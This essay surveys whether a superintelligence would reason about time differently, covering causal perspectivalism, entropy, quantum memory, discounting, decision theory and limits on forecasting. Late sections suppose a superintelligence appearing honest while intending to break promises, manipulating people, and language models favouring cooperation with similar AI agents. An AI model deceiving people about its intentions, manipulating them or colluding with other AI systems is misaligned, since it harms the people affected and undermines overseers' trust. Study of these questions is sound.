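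Price (2005), in *Causal Perspectivalism*, offers a way to accept both points. In his view causes are real, but which of two events counts as the cause depends on the standpoint of an agent, a being that makes choices. Roughly, *A* causes *B* if doing *A* is a way to bring about *B*. We know something about the past and make choices about the future, so for us causes come before their effects. To an agent that remembered what we call the future and made choices about what we call the past, our effects would be causes. For example, it might see breaking a cup as a way to make the cup fall.

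Price compares causes to other ideas that turned out to depend on one's situation, such as "up", which points in opposite directions in Spain and New Zealand. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used the same comparison for time in the 1890s. He suggested that some regions of the universe might run backwards compared with ours, and that the inhabitants wouldn't notice because they would also reverse the meanings of "past" and "future".

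If Price is right, two minds could disagree about which of two events was the cause, and neither would be mistaken. This is probably the best support philosophers have given for the premise that another mind could understand time and causation differently. But we can describe the disagreement completely, and we could translate between the two minds by swapping "cause" with "effect" and "earlier" with "later", much as a New Zealander can work out which way a Spaniard will point when asked which way is up.

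It is also hard to see how a superintelligence on Earth could have the reversed standpoint. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe the simplest machine that could have any standpoint. It needs a supply of usable energy, sensors, devices that act on the world, a memory and some way to learn. In their example, the machine fires particles at a hill. Slow particles roll back, and fast ones go over the top. If the machine gets a reward whenever a particle comes back, it learns to fire slow ones. It has then found a causal relation between its records of what it did and of what its sensors detected.

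Milburn and Shrapnel's machine has a built-in direction because the world does work on its sensors, while its other devices do work on the world. They conclude that causes depend on a standpoint, but that it need not be a human one. They also think the machine's direction must match the one in its surroundings, so if a superintelligence used our power stations and cameras, its causes would point the same way as ours.

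In *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*, Ismael (2023) thinks the direction of causation is objective because, in surroundings like ours, influence spreads into the future and not into the past. Price replies in *The Practical Arrow* that to explain why we can't affect the past, we also need to say that agents themselves are oriented in one direction in time. Their dispute matters little for our plans, because both accounts apply to a machine on Earth just as they do to a person.

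### Why we have records only of the past

Entropy is rising in the surroundings Ismael has in mind. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many arrangements of a thing's particles would look the same to us. Water has far more arrangements than ice, so a half-melted ice cube in a warm glass will almost certainly melt further. But the laws governing the particles work in both directions of time. As *Taming Entanglement* (2025) explains, the same reasoning therefore seems to show that the cube was also more melted a few minutes ago and has been freezing by itself in the warm glass.

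To avoid that absurd result, the philosopher David Albert adds the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. We then ignore any possible history that doesn't start that way. In nearly all the remaining histories, somebody put a solid ice cube in the glass.

Albert uses the same assumption to explain why we have records of the past but not of the future. Seeing a billiard ball at rest doesn't tell you whether it has hit anything in the last ten seconds. If you also know that it was rolling freely ten seconds ago, you can be fairly sure that it has. A footprint is a record in the same way, because we assume that the sand was smooth before anybody walked on it. We base that assumption on other records, and Albert thinks that the chain ends at the low-entropy beginning of the universe. We know of no equally special state at the other end of time,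 so we have no similar records of the future.

Other philosophers, including Barry Loewer in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, connect entropy with our sense that we can change only the future. If you had struck a match a minute ago, there might have been an explosion, but yesterday would have been almost exactly the same. On this account, yesterday stays the same because it has to fit the special beginning of the universe, and there is no special end that tomorrow has to fit.

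Presentists could give a shorter explanation of why there are no records of the future. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) notes that, on one view, there are no such records because there are no future facts to record. Eternalists can't say this, so they need something like Albert's account.

*Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) criticizes that account. It argues that we can't call the early universe special without a way to count its possible states, and that every way of counting either treats identical states as different or fails to explain the one-way direction of time. The paper still accepts that we have records of the past, such as photographs from 1940, and none of the future.

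### Whether a computer could remember the future

Stephen Hawking argued that computers are no freer than brains to work in the other direction, because recording something in a computer's memory raises total entropy. The usual support for this comes from Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must give off heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Hartle's robot erases a picture at every step, so running it backwards would be like a smashed egg reassembling itself. Hartle calculates that reversing the robot and everything it could observe for a day would require reversing every molecule and photon within 20 billion kilometres, more than 130 times the distance to the Sun.

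Maroney (2007) argues in *Does a Computer have an Arrow of Time?* that the argument from erasure is circular, because Landauer's result assumes that entropy is rising. In a universe where entropy fell, erasing a bit would absorb heat instead of releasing it, and a computer could carry out the same logical steps in the same order. Maroney concludes only that the heat from erasing information doesn't explain why a computer in our universe can't remember the future.

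Mlodinow and Brun have a better explanation, which works even for a memory that never erases anything. They imagine a sealed box with two chambers, most of its particles in the left one, and a turnstile in the gap between them. The turnstile moves one notch forward when a particle crosses to the right and one notch back when a particle returns. If you know where the turnstile started, you can work out from its position how many particles have crossed. If you somehow knew where it would end, you could also work out how many were still to cross, and the turnstile would seem to be a memory of the future.

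But a useful memory has to work in more than one situation. The turnstile still counts the particles correctly if you shift them slightly at the start. If you shift them slightly at the end and work backwards, however, they no longer gather on the left, and entropy rises towards the past. So the turnstile could "remember" only one exact future. Mlodinow and Brun compare it to a camera chip that can record only one scene and has to be replaced whenever anything in it moves.

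A superintelligence could still calculate what will happen, as astronomers do when they make a table of eclipses. Hartle counts such a table as a record of the future, but somebody has to work it out, whereas a camera can record the past without any understanding.

### The memory needed to run time backwards

Quantum computers may remove one difference between past and future. *Causal Asymmetry in a Quantum World* (Thompson, Garner and colleagues, 2017) compares how much information a model must store to predict a random process with how much it must store to reconstruct the process backwards. For a cannonball in flight, the amounts are the same, because its position and speed are enough for both. When a glass falls and shatters, predicting the pattern of shards requires a few facts about the glass, but reconstructing the fall may require facts about every shard.

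The main example is a coin in a box. At each step somebody shakes the box, which may turn the coin over, and the box prints 0 for heads or 1 for tails, except that it prints 2 instead of the first 0 in each run of 0s. So 1000110100 becomes 1200112120. To predict the next symbol, you only need to know whether the last one was a 1. Predicting from right to left is harder because you have to remember which of the three symbols you saw last. Before a 0 there can be a 0 or a 2, before a 2 there must be a 1, and before a 1 there can be any symbol.

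If the coin turns over half of the time, the best ordinary model needs an average of 1 bit of memory to run forwards and 1.5 bits to run backwards. A quantum model can store its possible memories in partly overlapping states, and it needs about 0.81 bits in either direction. For some other processes, the difference between the two directions can be arbitrarily large with ordinary memory, while a single three-level quantum system is enough for both. Thompson and colleagues also proved that, for any process of this kind, a quantum model in the harder direction never needs more memory than the best ordinary model in the easier one.

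Earlier work did not settle whether quantum models ever have a preferred direction. *Causal Asymmetry of Classical and Quantum Autonomous Agents* (2023) extends that work to agents that respond to inputs, and finds cases where the direction that requires storing less information is reversed when the agent uses quantum memory. So a machine's hardware can affect which direction is easier for it to model, and a superintelligence with quantum memory might reason from effects to causes as easily as from causes to effects.

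None of this would let a superintelligence see the future. A model that runs backwards starts from the later symbols, so somebody must already have them. Models that run forwards use only information from the past, and their probabilities are the same whether their memory is quantum or not. With a coin that turns over half of the time, two symbols are always equally likely to come next, and a superintelligence that bet on one of them would lose half of its bets.

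## How far ahead it plans, and choices that depend on being predicted

A superintelligence that can't see the future still has to decide how much weight to give it. Economists often describe such decisions with exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value for each further year of delay. If the discount rate is *r* a year, a reward of *A* that arrives after *t* years is worth

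*A*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ

today. At 1% a year, 100 dollars in ten years' time is worth about 90.50 dollars now, and 100 dollars in a century is worth about 37.

People all think at roughly the same pace, so we rarely ask whether a discount rate applies to calendar time or to thinking time. Suppose a mind runs a million times faster than ours and discounts at 1% per year of processing time. One hour on our clocks gives it 114 years of processing time, so it values a reward an hour away at about 32% of what the reward would be worth now. A day gives it more than 2,700 years, so it would rather have two dollars now than a trillion dollars tomorrow, even though a person who discounts at 1% per calendar year would seem unusually patient.

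In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) described this effect for "uploads", computer copies of human brains. To a fast upload, interest rates "would seem smaller", and investing would be less attractive. A savings account that pays 5% a year would pay the mind in the example 5% per million years of its own thinking. To persuade it to save, a bank would have to offer more than 1% every 31.6 seconds. Hanson thought interest rates might rise if fast uploads could also build wealth at a pace that matched their speed. Slower people would then be much more tempted to save.

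This kind of impatience would make some human plans fail. A government might promise a superintelligence a payment at the end of the year for good behaviour, or threaten it with a penalty next month, and neither would influence it. But a forecaster who knew the speedup factor and the discount rate could quickly work out that both would fail.

The same mind might also be very patient. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that an advanced civilisation running as software could slow itself down or hibernate. They argue that a delayed reward would then lose value only according to how much of the delay the civilisation experienced. If so, the mind in the example could switch itself off until tomorrow and collect its trillion dollars without experiencing the wait.

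Whether a pause works depends on why the mind discounts the future. If it discounts only because it dislikes waiting, a pause solves the problem. If it discounts because somebody might destroy it or refuse to pay, that danger continues while it is switched off, and may well be greater. A forecaster would therefore need to know why the mind discounts as well as its discount rate.

Competition may also eliminate impatient minds. In a later essay, *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson notes that animals evolved brains that plan over part of a chase, that farmers had to learn to save grain for winter and spring planting, and that organisations today can manage modest plans lasting a few years. He expects whoever learns to plan well over much longer periods to dominate eventually. He also suggests giving long-term decisions to brain copies that run slowly, since they would look further ahead. A superintelligence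 made up of many copies could do the same, so we shouldn't assume a fast one would be short-sighted.

### Waiting for the universe to cool

Sandberg and colleagues considered a civilisation willing to wait hundreds of billions of years. Landauer's minimum heat for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so a given amount of energy allows more computing when the surroundings are colder. Space is now about three degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as the universe expands. In around 270 billion years it will be a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero. The paper estimates that it will stop cooling in about 1.4 trillion years, at a temperature about 10³⁰ times lower than today's.

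A civilisation that wanted to do as much computing as possible might therefore gather its fuel, go dormant and wake up when space was colder. Sandberg and colleagues proposed this as an explanation for why we see no aliens. They called it the "aestivation hypothesis", after the biological term for an animal sleeping through a hot summer. By their figures, the mass of the Earth, turned into energy in that cold future, would power more computing than the whole observable universe would if it were turned into energy now. In the most extreme version, the civilisation would pause for 100 quadrillion years after erasing each bit. It wouldn't notice the pauses, because its experience would slow down along with its computers.

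Only an agent with almost no discount rate would wait a trillion years for a 10³⁰-fold gain. An agent that discounts at 1% per year of external time would wait at most about 6,900 years for it. Waiting the full trillion years requires a rate below about seven billionths of one percent per year.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that even a perfectly patient civilisation would have no reason to wait. A computer that erases bits has to get rid of entropy, but it doesn't have to send it into the background radiation. The universe is full of hot and cold objects, and an engine that runs on the difference between them can power the erasing and put the entropy into the colder one. The civilisation loses nothing by doing this today. It would have a reason to wait only after it had taken all the matter it could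 reach and used up every such difference. Until then, the falling temperature of space would be one more reason to take matter quickly.

*Hidden universal expansion*, by one of the people who proposed the hypothesis, describes a related problem. Even a sleeping civilisation ought to leave machines running to collect gas and stop stars from drifting out of their galaxies, and we see no sign of such machines. In an online discussion of the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, one reader argued that anyone who used matter straight away would spread and crowd out those who waited. The hypothesis avoids this second problem only by assuming that the sleepers can defend their territory.

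Bennett and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about physics. The more important point for forecasters is that both sides imagined the same patient civilisation and predicted opposite behaviour. Even if we know that an agent values the future as much as the present, we can't predict what it will do unless we also know what it would gain by waiting. A plan that lasts a trillion years can still leave evidence we can check now. Sandberg and colleagues suggest looking for anything that slows the loss of matter from galaxies, or for groups of galaxies held together with more mass than standard theory predicts.

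### Two boxes

A superintelligence might also make choices that seem to affect the past. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face two boxes, an open one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is usually right has already studied you and guessed what you will do. She put the million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

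Evidential decision theory tells you to choose the act that you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability *R*, whichever choice people make. If you take one box, you can expect

1,000,000*R*

dollars on average, and if you take both, you can expect

1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *R*).

Taking one box yields more on average when 2,000,000*R* is more than 1,001,000, or *R* is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box yields $900,000 on average and taking two yields $101,000.

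Under causal decision theory, you consider only what your choice will cause, and it can't change whether the money is already in the closed box. If the probability that the money is there is *p*, taking only the closed box gets you 1,000,000*p* dollars on average, and taking both gets you 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000, whatever *p* is and however good the predictor is.

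Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for 57 years without agreeing. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks they have made the predictor too mysterious. Groups of people differ in almost every habit, so anyone with records of past choices could predict better than chance by sorting people into categories. Philosophy graduate students, for example, might take both boxes more often than most people. Neal argues that with a realistic predictor like this you should take both boxes, because leaving $1,000 behind won't change the category the predictor put you in.

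Neal treats a nearly perfect predictor differently. He argues that the predictor could be so accurate only by simulating your thoughts in detail. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulated one. Suppose the two are equally likely and you want the real person to be paid. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, and if you are real, it costs you $1,000. Taking one box gains the real person $499,500 on average, so even causal decision theory recommends it.

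In both versions, causes come before their effects. Suppose the predictor examines you on Monday and fills the box on Tuesday, and you choose on Wednesday. The way you think on Monday leads to both her prediction and your choice. Similarly, a teacher who knows that a pupil always forgets his lunch may buy him a sandwich the day before. The teacher buys it because of what she already knows about him, so the next day's forgetting doesn't cause the purchase.

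### Choosing for every copy of the decision

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that causal decision theory overlooks an important link between a decision and an accurate prediction of it. They treat a decision as the output of a procedure, much as 7,336 is the output of adding 6,288 and 1,048. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will give the same answer to that sum, although neither affects the other. In the same way, if a predictor has an accurate model of how you decide, her model and your brain will give the same answer.

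To apply the theory, you ask what else is running your decision procedure or an accurate model of it. You imagine that the procedure gives a particular answer everywhere it runs, leave everything that doesn't depend on it unchanged, and work out what would happen. You do this for each possible answer and choose the one with the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model gives the same answer as your procedure. The closed box is therefore probably full if that answer is "one box" and probably empty if it is "both", so you take only the closed box.

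The same reasoning applies to two people who think exactly alike and must choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal reasoners both defect, since each gains $1,000 by defecting whatever the other does, and they get $1,000 each. Functional reasoners realise that they will both reach the same conclusion, so they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

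Evidential reasoners would also cooperate, but Yudkowsky and Soares use another example to distinguish evidential from functional reasoning. In it, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. An evidential reasoner refuses to smoke because smoking would be bad news about her arteries. A functional reasoner who enjoys smoking smokes, because the lesion contains no model of how she decides. A causal reasoner would smoke too. Before the predictor's visit, she would accept at once an offer to bind herself to taking one box, but she would turn down a similar offer to bind herself not to smoke. This suggests that the two problems differ in some way that matters.

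Wei Dai proposed a closely related theory, updateless decision theory, in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a rule for how to respond to anything it might observe. It picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, and keeps to it even if a different act later looks better.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put a million dollars in one box only if she expected you to leave the $1,000 in the other when you saw the million. Once you see the million, you know you will get it whether or not you take the $1,000, and Neal notes that most supporters of both evidential and causal decision theory say you should take both boxes. An updateless agent instead compares the policy of leaving the $1,000 with the policy of taking it. It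 leaves the $1,000, because people who would do so usually find the million, while people who would take it usually find an empty box.

Derek Parfit's story of the hitchhiker has the same structure but is more realistic. You are dying in a desert without any cash. A driver offers to take you to town if you will pay her $1,000 when you get there. She is good at reading faces and will leave you behind unless she thinks you will pay. Once in town, a causal reasoner wouldn't pay, because paying would gain them nothing. An evidential reasoner wouldn't pay either, because they would already know they were safe. The driver would see this in their faces and leave them both in the desert. A functional or updateless reasoner would pay, so the driver would take them to town.

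| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one | Take one |
| Two people who think alike | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking and the lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Hitchhiker, safely in town | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

### Objections

Defenders of causal theory have long replied that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, so rational people aren't at fault if they end up poorer. Somebody could also invent a predictor who rewards people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor rewards people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor cares only about which boxes she expects them to take. Anyone who predictably takes one box can get the million. This seems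 a fair reply to the charge that the problem is rigged, but it doesn't show that taking one box is rational once the money is in place.

The philosopher William MacAskill raised a more troubling case in 2019. You must choose between two boxes, Left and Right. Right costs you $100. Left is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if she expected you to choose Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She has left a note saying that she expected you to choose Right and that the bomb is in Left. Under functional decision theory, you should choose Left and be blown up, because a policy of choosing Left saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. MacAskill found this absurd. Defenders answer that a person who would choose Left will almost certainly never see such a note, but this doesn't help someone who already has one.

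It is also unclear what counts as a model of your decision procedure. Neal's realistic predictor has only records of what people in your category did, not a model of you. If her method gradually became more detailed, it would at some point count as a model, and the theory's advice could switch from taking two boxes to taking one although hardly anything had changed. To apply the theory, you also have to imagine a fixed procedure giving an answer that it doesn't in fact give, which is rather like imagining that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something else. Philosophers haven't agreed on what else would then be different.

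### Forecasting an agent with a policy

A forecaster needs to know which theory the agent follows, not which theory is right. Somebody who mistook a functional reasoner for a causal one would get four of the five rows in the table wrong, while somebody who knew its policy would get all five right. The first person might well think a superintelligence had a strange idea of time if it paid a debt after its creditor had lost all power over it. But the forecast "It will pay the driver on 1 March" has a clear meaning for both people.

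The hitchhiker also has a strong reason to be easy to predict, since nobody will give her a lift otherwise. How strong depends on how well the driver reads people. If the rescue is worth *V* to you, the price is *c* and the driver judges people correctly with probability *R*, then someone who would pay can expect *R*(*V* − *c*), and someone who wouldn't can expect (1 − *R*)*V*. Being a payer is better if *R* is more than

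*V*/(2*V* − *c*).

If the rescue is worth $1,000,000 and the price is $1,000, the driver only needs to be right slightly more than 50% of the time. At a price of $900,000, she needs to be right about 91% of the time.

If people could tell, even a little better than chance, whether a superintelligence meant to keep its word, one that followed functional or updateless decision theory would have reason to keep promises that had brought it a large benefit and were easy to keep. It would have less reason to keep promises that required it to give up a lot. If it could look honest to us whatever it intended, our trust wouldn't depend on how it really decided, and neither theory would give it any reason to keep its word.

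AI systems are easier to predict than people in at least one way. Neal considers simulating a human being to be far beyond present technology, but a developer can run a copy of a language model on the same input to predict what it will do, so Newcomb's problem is almost an ordinary situation for such a system.

### How language models answer

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published the first large set of questions for testing how language models reason about problems like Newcomb's. The set measures ability with questions whose answers all decision theorists accept, and attitude with questions on which the theories disagree. The models of the time differed a good deal in attitude, but each was fairly consistent across types of question. The more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory.

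*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses questions of this kind to measure how alike two AI agents are. Both agents take the same multiple-choice test, and their similarity is the share of questions they answer the same way. Two agents that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time. One question asks whether two exact copies should cooperate when neither can see the other's choice. Another asks whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she plays the game with transparent boxes. A mask could be worth buying for an evidential reasoner, who would take both boxes if she could see the million but would leave the $1,000 behind if she couldn't.

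The paper reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. Evidential and functional decision theory would both recommend cooperation between agents that think alike, and causal decision theory would not. The result doesn't prove the models reason by either theory, because they could have learned from human writing that people tend to help those who resemble them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could tell a model that its partner resembles it in name and origin but makes decisions differently. A model following functional decision theory would have no reason to cooperate with that partner.

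## Limits on prediction that hold for every mind

An agent that discounts the future, or decides whether to trust a promise, needs some view of what will happen. Unless a superintelligence always knew what would happen, it would have to weigh possible outcomes, as people do. It would therefore still make forecasts, contrary to the claim that its different understanding of time would lead it to abandon them.

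A superintelligence would probably use probabilities, or something that works the same way. Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and also gives no rain a 60% chance. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Any mind that acts on its uncertainty has a reason to avoid a guaranteed loss like this.

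### Errors that keep doubling

How far ahead you can forecast a chaotic system, such as the weather, depends on how small your errors are at the start. Let *δ* be the error in your measurement of the starting point, and Δ the largest error you can accept in the forecast. Then, as Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues explain in *Predictability*, you can forecast for a time of about

*t* = (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*δ*),

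where *λ* is the rate at which small errors grow and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, a large improvement in measurement buys little extra time. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, which makes *λ* about 0.46 per day. Measurements a thousand times finer then add only about 15 days, and measurements a million times finer add 30.

Physicists know the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in eight trillion. If someone measured the whole atmosphere that precisely, the errors in a forecast would double about every day and a half and be as large as the weather's normal variation after about 64 days. Forecasting on 5 December 2026 whether it will rain in Geneva exactly ten years later would require errors small enough to double 2,435 times without spoiling the forecast. They would have to start about 10⁷³³ times smaller than the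 weather's normal variation. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

AI Impacts considers a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics, so any limit it meets also applies to lesser minds. Such a mind could fail to outdo us at a task because the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that no mind can do it well, like forecasting a chaotic system far into the future.

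Pinball shows how quickly prediction can fail. Suppose the ball travels 10 centimetres between round posts, and its centre is 2 centimetres from a post's centre when they touch. If the ball is slightly to one side of where you thought, it leaves the post at a slightly different angle, and by the next post the error is about eleven times larger. An error the width of an atom grows to 2 centimetres in eight bounces, so you can no longer tell which post the ball will hit. Quantum mechanics limits how exactly anybody can know both where the ball is and how fast it is moving. Even with the best possible knowledge, nobody could predict the path of an 80-gram ball beyond about fifteen bounces.

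People may be hard to predict for the same reason. According to AI Impacts, single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows whether the whole brain does. It thinks some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable for any mind, and that this might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

Chaos often leaves averages predictable, which is why we can still expect July to be warmer than January. But AI Impacts points out that in some systems the averages also change unpredictably.

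### A limit that better instruments may not move

Under the formula, you can forecast as far ahead as you like if you can keep making the initial error *δ* smaller. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that this isn't true of some systems. In those systems, two states that differ by a small error would become as different as two states picked at random, after a time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

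Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why. Errors about the position of a large storm double roughly every three days. Errors about the clouds inside it double faster, errors about the eddies inside the clouds double faster still, and each of these spreads to the larger scales. Suppose a weather model works for seven days, and you halve the size of the smallest thing it can represent. If errors at the new scale grow twice as fast, you gain only half of the original seven days, and the next halving gains a quarter. The total is

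7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days,

however many times you halve. Only a forecaster with no error at all could go further.

Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the standard equations for fluids have this property. *Butterfly effects*, a letter in reply in Physics Today, argues that friction between molecules would stop a butterfly's flap from becoming a tornado. That may be right about butterflies, but larger disturbances that no forecaster measures would still have this effect.

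Two recent studies suggest that weather may be predictable beyond the usual limit of about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used an AI weather model called GraphCast to make retrospective forecasts for 2020. They repeatedly made small adjustments to the starting conditions to bring each forecast closer to what had happened. With the adjusted starting conditions, errors at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for about a month. But the method requires knowing the outcome in advance, so nobody could have used it in 2020. Part of the adjustment also seems to have corrected faults in GraphCast rather than in the measurements, because the same starting conditions cut errors by at most 21% in a different model.

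The other study found that AI weather models may do well partly because they ignore detail. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward in one-day steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that uses one-hour steps, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as Lorenz described, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The researchers think that a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small, fast processes without picking up their errors. The hourly version could also do worse because it takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add a mistake, but experiments on a much simpler system supported the researchers' explanation.

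A superintelligence might forecast large weather patterns further ahead than Lorenz expected, perhaps by leaving out most of what it knew. Extending forecasts from two weeks to a month would be a great achievement, but the superintelligence could still give only probabilities for Geneva's weather in 2036.

### Chance and hidden variables

Some events seem to be unpredictable even without chaos. Quantum mechanics gives a radioactive atom a 50% chance of decaying within its half-life, and two identical atoms can decay at different times. If this randomness is fundamental, even a mind that knew everything about an atom couldn't predict when it would decay.

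The Conversation suggested that a superintelligence might find hidden variables that determine such events. People have found hidden causes behind other events that seemed random. For example, somebody who knows the software behind a badly designed lottery can predict the winning numbers. But in 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that hidden variables of the most natural kind can't explain what quantum mechanics predicts.

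A game shows how the proof works. In each round, two players in separate laboratories each toss a coin and then write down 0 or 1, without knowing how the other's coin landed. They win by writing different digits if both coins land heads, and by writing the same digit otherwise. If they agree to always write 0, they win three rounds out of four on average.

No plan made in advance can do better. To win every time, the first player's digit for tails would have to match both of the second player's digits, and the first player's digit for heads would have to match the second player's digit for tails. All four digits would then be the same, but the two players' digits for heads have to differ.

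If each player instead uses the coin to choose how to measure one of a pair of entangled particles, and writes down the result, quantum mechanics predicts that they will win about 85% of the time. Experiments have confirmed equivalent predictions, and in 2015 several teams did so while closing the main loopholes, so the particles can't simply be carrying answers fixed when they left their source.

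A few kinds of hidden variable have not been ruled out. In a theory that David Bohm published in 1952, particles always have definite positions, but what happens to one particle can instantly affect another far away. Even in Bohm's theory, observers normally can't learn the positions well enough to predict outcomes better than standard quantum mechanics allows. A superintelligence that found a way to do so could send signals faster than light.

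Another possibility is that whatever fixed the particles' measurement results also fixed how the coins would fall. In 2018 physicists replaced the coins with light that had left quasars more than seven billion years ago, so any common cause would have to be older than that. Most physicists find this explanation too contrived to take seriously, though no experiment can completely exclude it.

On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe, so no result is a matter of chance. A superintelligence that believed this could list all the results in advance. It still couldn't say which one it was about to see, much like the professor who doesn't know that it is noon.

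Hidden variables would therefore help a superintelligence only if it could measure them, and Bell's theorem makes that look very unlikely. Even if it could, the pinball would still be chaotic, so any remaining measurement error would keep growing.

### Computations without a shortcut

Even a mind with perfect information might have to work through every step of a process to learn its outcome. An astronomer can calculate an eclipse in 2100 without working through every day until then, because the orbits follow regular patterns. But Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes have no such shortcut, a property he calls computational irreducibility.

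His favourite example, Rule 30, starts with a row of white squares with one black square in the middle. If a square and its right-hand neighbour are both white, then in the next row the square takes the colour its left-hand neighbour had. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. The middle column soon looks random, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for a proof that nobody can find its *n*th colour with much less work than running through *n* rows.

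Nobody has proved that most processes in nature are like this. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. This limit applies to a superintelligence too if its thinking is a computation.

A fast mind can often predict an irreducible process by running a copy of it faster than the original. Irreducibility strictly limits prediction only when the process already runs about as fast as the machine predicting it, or is too large to copy. Both are probably true of a storm, since no computer could track all of its molecules. Many processes also have features that anyone can predict without following the details. For example, the middle column of Rule 30 seems to be about half black, however far down you go.

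### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Boffetta and colleagues assume throughout that the observer is outside the system, to avoid what they call the problem of self-prediction. A superintelligence on Earth would be inside the system it was trying to predict. Some predictions about oneself can't come true, as in the earlier example of the computer that has to say whether its next answer will be "no".

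Many other forecasts can come true even when published. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecaster can often allow for the effect of publishing a forecast. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if no forecast were published, but for each point a forecast puts her above 50%, enough supporters stay at home to lower her share by half a point. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because she would get 55%, but a forecast of 56.7% would come true. This works when people respond gradually to the forecast, whereas the computer can only choose between "yes" and "no".

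Prediction is even harder when two superintelligences compete. Suppose each secretly places a coin heads or tails up, and then both show their coins. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If each could always predict the other, both would win every round, which is impossible. So at least one of them can't always predict the other, however capable they are. Two equally good players would do best to choose at random, and each would expect to win half the time. A world with several competing superintelligences would contain events that some of them could only give odds on.

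### Steering instead of predicting

A superintelligence can still control some systems that it can't predict far ahead. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the winter's weather, because it measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room gets cold. If errors double every 1.5 days, they grow by 59% a day. An agent that can measure the error daily and remove 40% of it will keep it shrinking, even if it couldn't forecast the same system a month ahead. A good pinball player similarly catches the ball on a flipper and holds it still before the next shot, so that only the next second or two has to be predictable.

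Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system, since a small push eventually has a large effect. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers had a spacecraft near the Earth with little fuel left. They used small, carefully timed engine burns and five passes of the Moon to send it through the tail of a comet in 1985.

An agent can also prepare so that an unpredictable event doesn't matter. For example, a sound roof keeps a warehouse's contents dry whether or not it rains. These limits therefore restrict what a superintelligence could foresee more than what it could achieve.

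Steering also has limits. The engineers could send the spacecraft to the comet only because they could calculate what each burn would do. An agent that wanted to move a storm would have to know the surrounding air accurately enough to distinguish the effect of its own push from the effects of everything it hadn't measured. It would also have to keep correcting the storm's path, or the storm would drift away again. Other agents might resist its efforts, or make their choices at random so that it couldn't prepare for them.

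For the same reason, chaos in the brain seems unlikely to protect people from manipulation. A salesman watches a customer's face and changes his pitch, so he doesn't need to forecast everything the customer will say. Unpredictability would protect the customer better if they could get away from the salesman for a week, because he couldn't adjust to their reactions.

Steering the future can make it more predictable for human forecasters too. We can predict the temperature of a heated room on 5 December 2036 much better than the temperature of the street outside if we know what the thermostat will be set to.

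### AI forecasts of world events in 2026

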